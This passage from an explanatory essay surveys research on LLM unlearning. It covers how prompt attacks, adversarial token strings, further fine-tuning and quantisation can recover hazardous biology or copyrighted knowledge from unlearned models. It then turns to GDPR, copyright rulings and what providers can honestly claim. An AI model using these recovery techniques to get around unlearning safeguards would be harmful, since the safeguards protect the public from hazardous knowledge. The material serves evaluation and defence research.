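*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) found larger differences between methods. It tested eight methods that change a model's parameters, using WMDP's multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. The original model answered 66.5% correctly, and two of the methods, RMU and ELM, reduced this to about 30%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Placing irrelevant text in another language before the question raised ELM's score to 57.3% but had no comparable effect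 on the other methods.

Jang and colleagues also trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the right answer from the model's internal activity. The probes could not do this for the RMU model. For the ELM model, they could once the irrelevant text was in the prompt, so the knowledge had survived. TAR resisted the attacks too, but lost some general ability.

The claim that RMU resists prompts is too general, because RMU did well in this study but worst of the four in Gupta and colleagues' study. The two studies used RMU to make models forget different things, and on the invented authors the RMU model was already the least like a retrained model before any attack.

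A method can also look secure because it has damaged the model. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) compared twelve methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. NPO and RMU scored almost the same on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, at 28% and 27%. When the models had to answer in their own words, 2% of NPO's responses conveyed the correct answer, compared with 16% of RMU's and 70% of the original model's.

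NPO's answers cast doubt on its apparent lead over the other methods. In the example Fan and colleagues give, the NPO model repeats a meaningless string, whereas a model that had never studied hazardous biology would still write sentences. Fan and colleagues suggest that this kind of damage may also explain why NPO and similar methods resisted jailbreaks better. In their overall ranking, RMU best balanced forgetting with remaining useful.

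Edited parameters can also lose their protection after release. Fan and colleagues found that further training weakened it, especially training on the forgotten subject, but also training on unrelated tasks. Some methods designed to withstand such training held up better. Quantisation, which compresses a model by storing each parameter in fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware, can also restore knowledge. After a model had unlearned a set of books with NPO, it scored 2.10 on a test of knowledge about them. Storing its parameters in four bits raised the score to 30.30. The same compression had no such effect on WMDP, so the risk depends on what the model has to forget. Someone who downloads a model and compresses it for ordinary reasons could recover part of a book unintentionally.

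*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) raises the opposite concern, that some tests exaggerate how much a model has kept. A common test trains the unlearned model a little further and checks whether the knowledge returns. If it does, testers usually conclude that the model had only hidden it. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on questions about other invented authors improved significantly. Phi-1.5 had no earlier knowledge of those authors to recover, so it must have picked up patterns in how the benchmark's questions and answers fit together.

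A prompt can carry information too. Some tests search by computer for a string of 100 tokens that makes an unlearned model answer WMDP questions. Feng and colleagues compared the information needed to get 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions right with the information such a string can hold, given a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens:

$$1300\times\log_2 4\times 0.55\approx 1430\ \text{bits},\qquad 100\times\log_2 32000\approx 1500\ \text{bits}$$

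The string could in principle contain the answers, but the search used fewer than ten questions, so it can't have encoded 1,300 answers one by one. However, another string, produced using just seven questions and a model that had memorised the test, raised an ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. A rise of that size after an attack therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model had concealed anything.

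Feng and colleagues recommend tests that add as little information as possible and that match how people will use the model. Gupta and colleagues' hostile prompts do fairly well on the first point, because the model that wrote them was not trained on TOFU, but the prompts still need the missing baseline.

These doubts apply to methods that change the parameters, so they don't bear on a retrieved instruction.

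### What data protection law requires

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data without undue delay in certain cases, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data, relied on consent that the person has withdrawn, or processed the data unlawfully. The right has exceptions, for example for freedom of expression and legal claims. Feng and colleagues list similar rights in the UK and California.

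The GDPR doesn't define erasure, but it distinguishes it from restriction. Article 18 lets people ask an organisation to limit its use of their data in some situations, including when the use is unlawful and they prefer restriction to erasure. The regulation's preamble lists making data unavailable to users as an example of restriction. An unlearning entry is much closer to that than to erasure. This argument rests on the structure of the law, and a court might not accept it for model parameters.

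It also assumes that the parameters contain personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that a language model does not store personal data, although its inputs and outputs may contain it. On that view, Article 17 would not apply to the parameters.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, took a less general position in Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December. It says authorities should decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model qualifies only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through questions, intentionally or not. Authorities must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

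The opinion is guidance for the authorities, not a court judgment. Its test looks hard to pass with an unlearning entry. Users need only a text box and a design that anyone can read about to try to override the entry, and this worked in about one case in six on Llama 2. Where the weights are public, authorities would also have to consider people who use the model without the entry. A model that never memorised the woman's address could pass, but it could do so without the entry.

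Suppression can help a company justify processing personal data, even if it does not amount to erasure. A company may process personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that the individual's rights do not outweigh. In its opinion, the Board mentions techniques applied after training to remove or suppress personal data among the measures that may help the company's case.

Campaigners have directly challenged blocking. In 2024, the Austrian privacy organisation noyb complained that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, but only by blocking all information about them. In March 2025, noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of his children. ChatGPT had stopped giving that answer,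 but noyb argued that the false information might remain inside the model and that a company can't comply with the GDPR by hiding data it still processes. It relied mainly on the GDPR's accuracy requirement for personal data. These are one party's arguments, not settled law.

### Two courts on whether a model contains a copy

Copyright raises a similar question, and two courts gave different answers in November 2025. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its parameters do not store or reproduce the pictures used to train it. A week later, the Munich Regional Court ruled for the music rights society GEMA against OpenAI, holding that a model which has memorised song lyrics contains a reproduction of them in its parameters, and that reproducing them in answers also infringes copyright.

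The cases involved different laws and different kinds of model, and both are first-instance judgments. Under the London reasoning, the dispute is mostly about training and output, so a reliable block on output could resolve much of it. Under the Munich reasoning, a model that has memorised passages of *The Salt Ledger* still contains a copy even when the assistant refuses to quote them. The entry would prevent further infringing answers without removing that copy.

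### When suppression is enough, and what a provider can claim

Suppression is a useful first step in answering an erasure request. The provider can stop most disclosures within minutes, using an entry that doesn't contain the person's record, and then delete the record from its own files and keep it out of future training. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* treats attenuation inside the model as the minimum defence for memorised personal data, and an instruction can't provide that. The provider can truthfully say that it has restricted what its assistant discloses, but it should not say that it has deleted the data from the model or that the model has forgotten the person.

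For *copyright*, the survey treats behavioural suppression as sufficient, because the typical adversary only asks questions and looks for copied text. That is reasonable for casual readers, but a publisher preparing a lawsuit can ask many times, and under the Munich judgment the contents of the parameters matter too. The operator could tell the novelist: "We have instructed our assistant not to discuss your book, and it declined 496 of 500 test questions." It would first need to run that test on its own system, and it would need to add that determined users may still get answers and that the vendor's model is unchanged.

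For *hazardous knowledge*, the survey sets true forgetting as the minimum, since one success by a capable attacker may be enough to cause harm. Even true forgetting would leave the problem of ununlearning, so a provider also needs filters on questions and answers, and restrictions on who can use the original model. A retrieved instruction can easily add a layer of protection. A provider that relies on such an instruction can claim to have reduced harmful answers to the questions it tested, but not that the model lacks the dangerous capability.

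*Regional rules* suit the method best, because they often concern what a service shows to people in a particular place. A provider can run one model everywhere and attach a different set of entries in each country. Removal would be unsuitable, since the same answer may be lawful in another country. Users may evade the restriction by appearing to be elsewhere, and the provider has to check that each country's entries reach the prompt. It can then accurately describe the result as a restriction on the service in that country rather than as unlearning.
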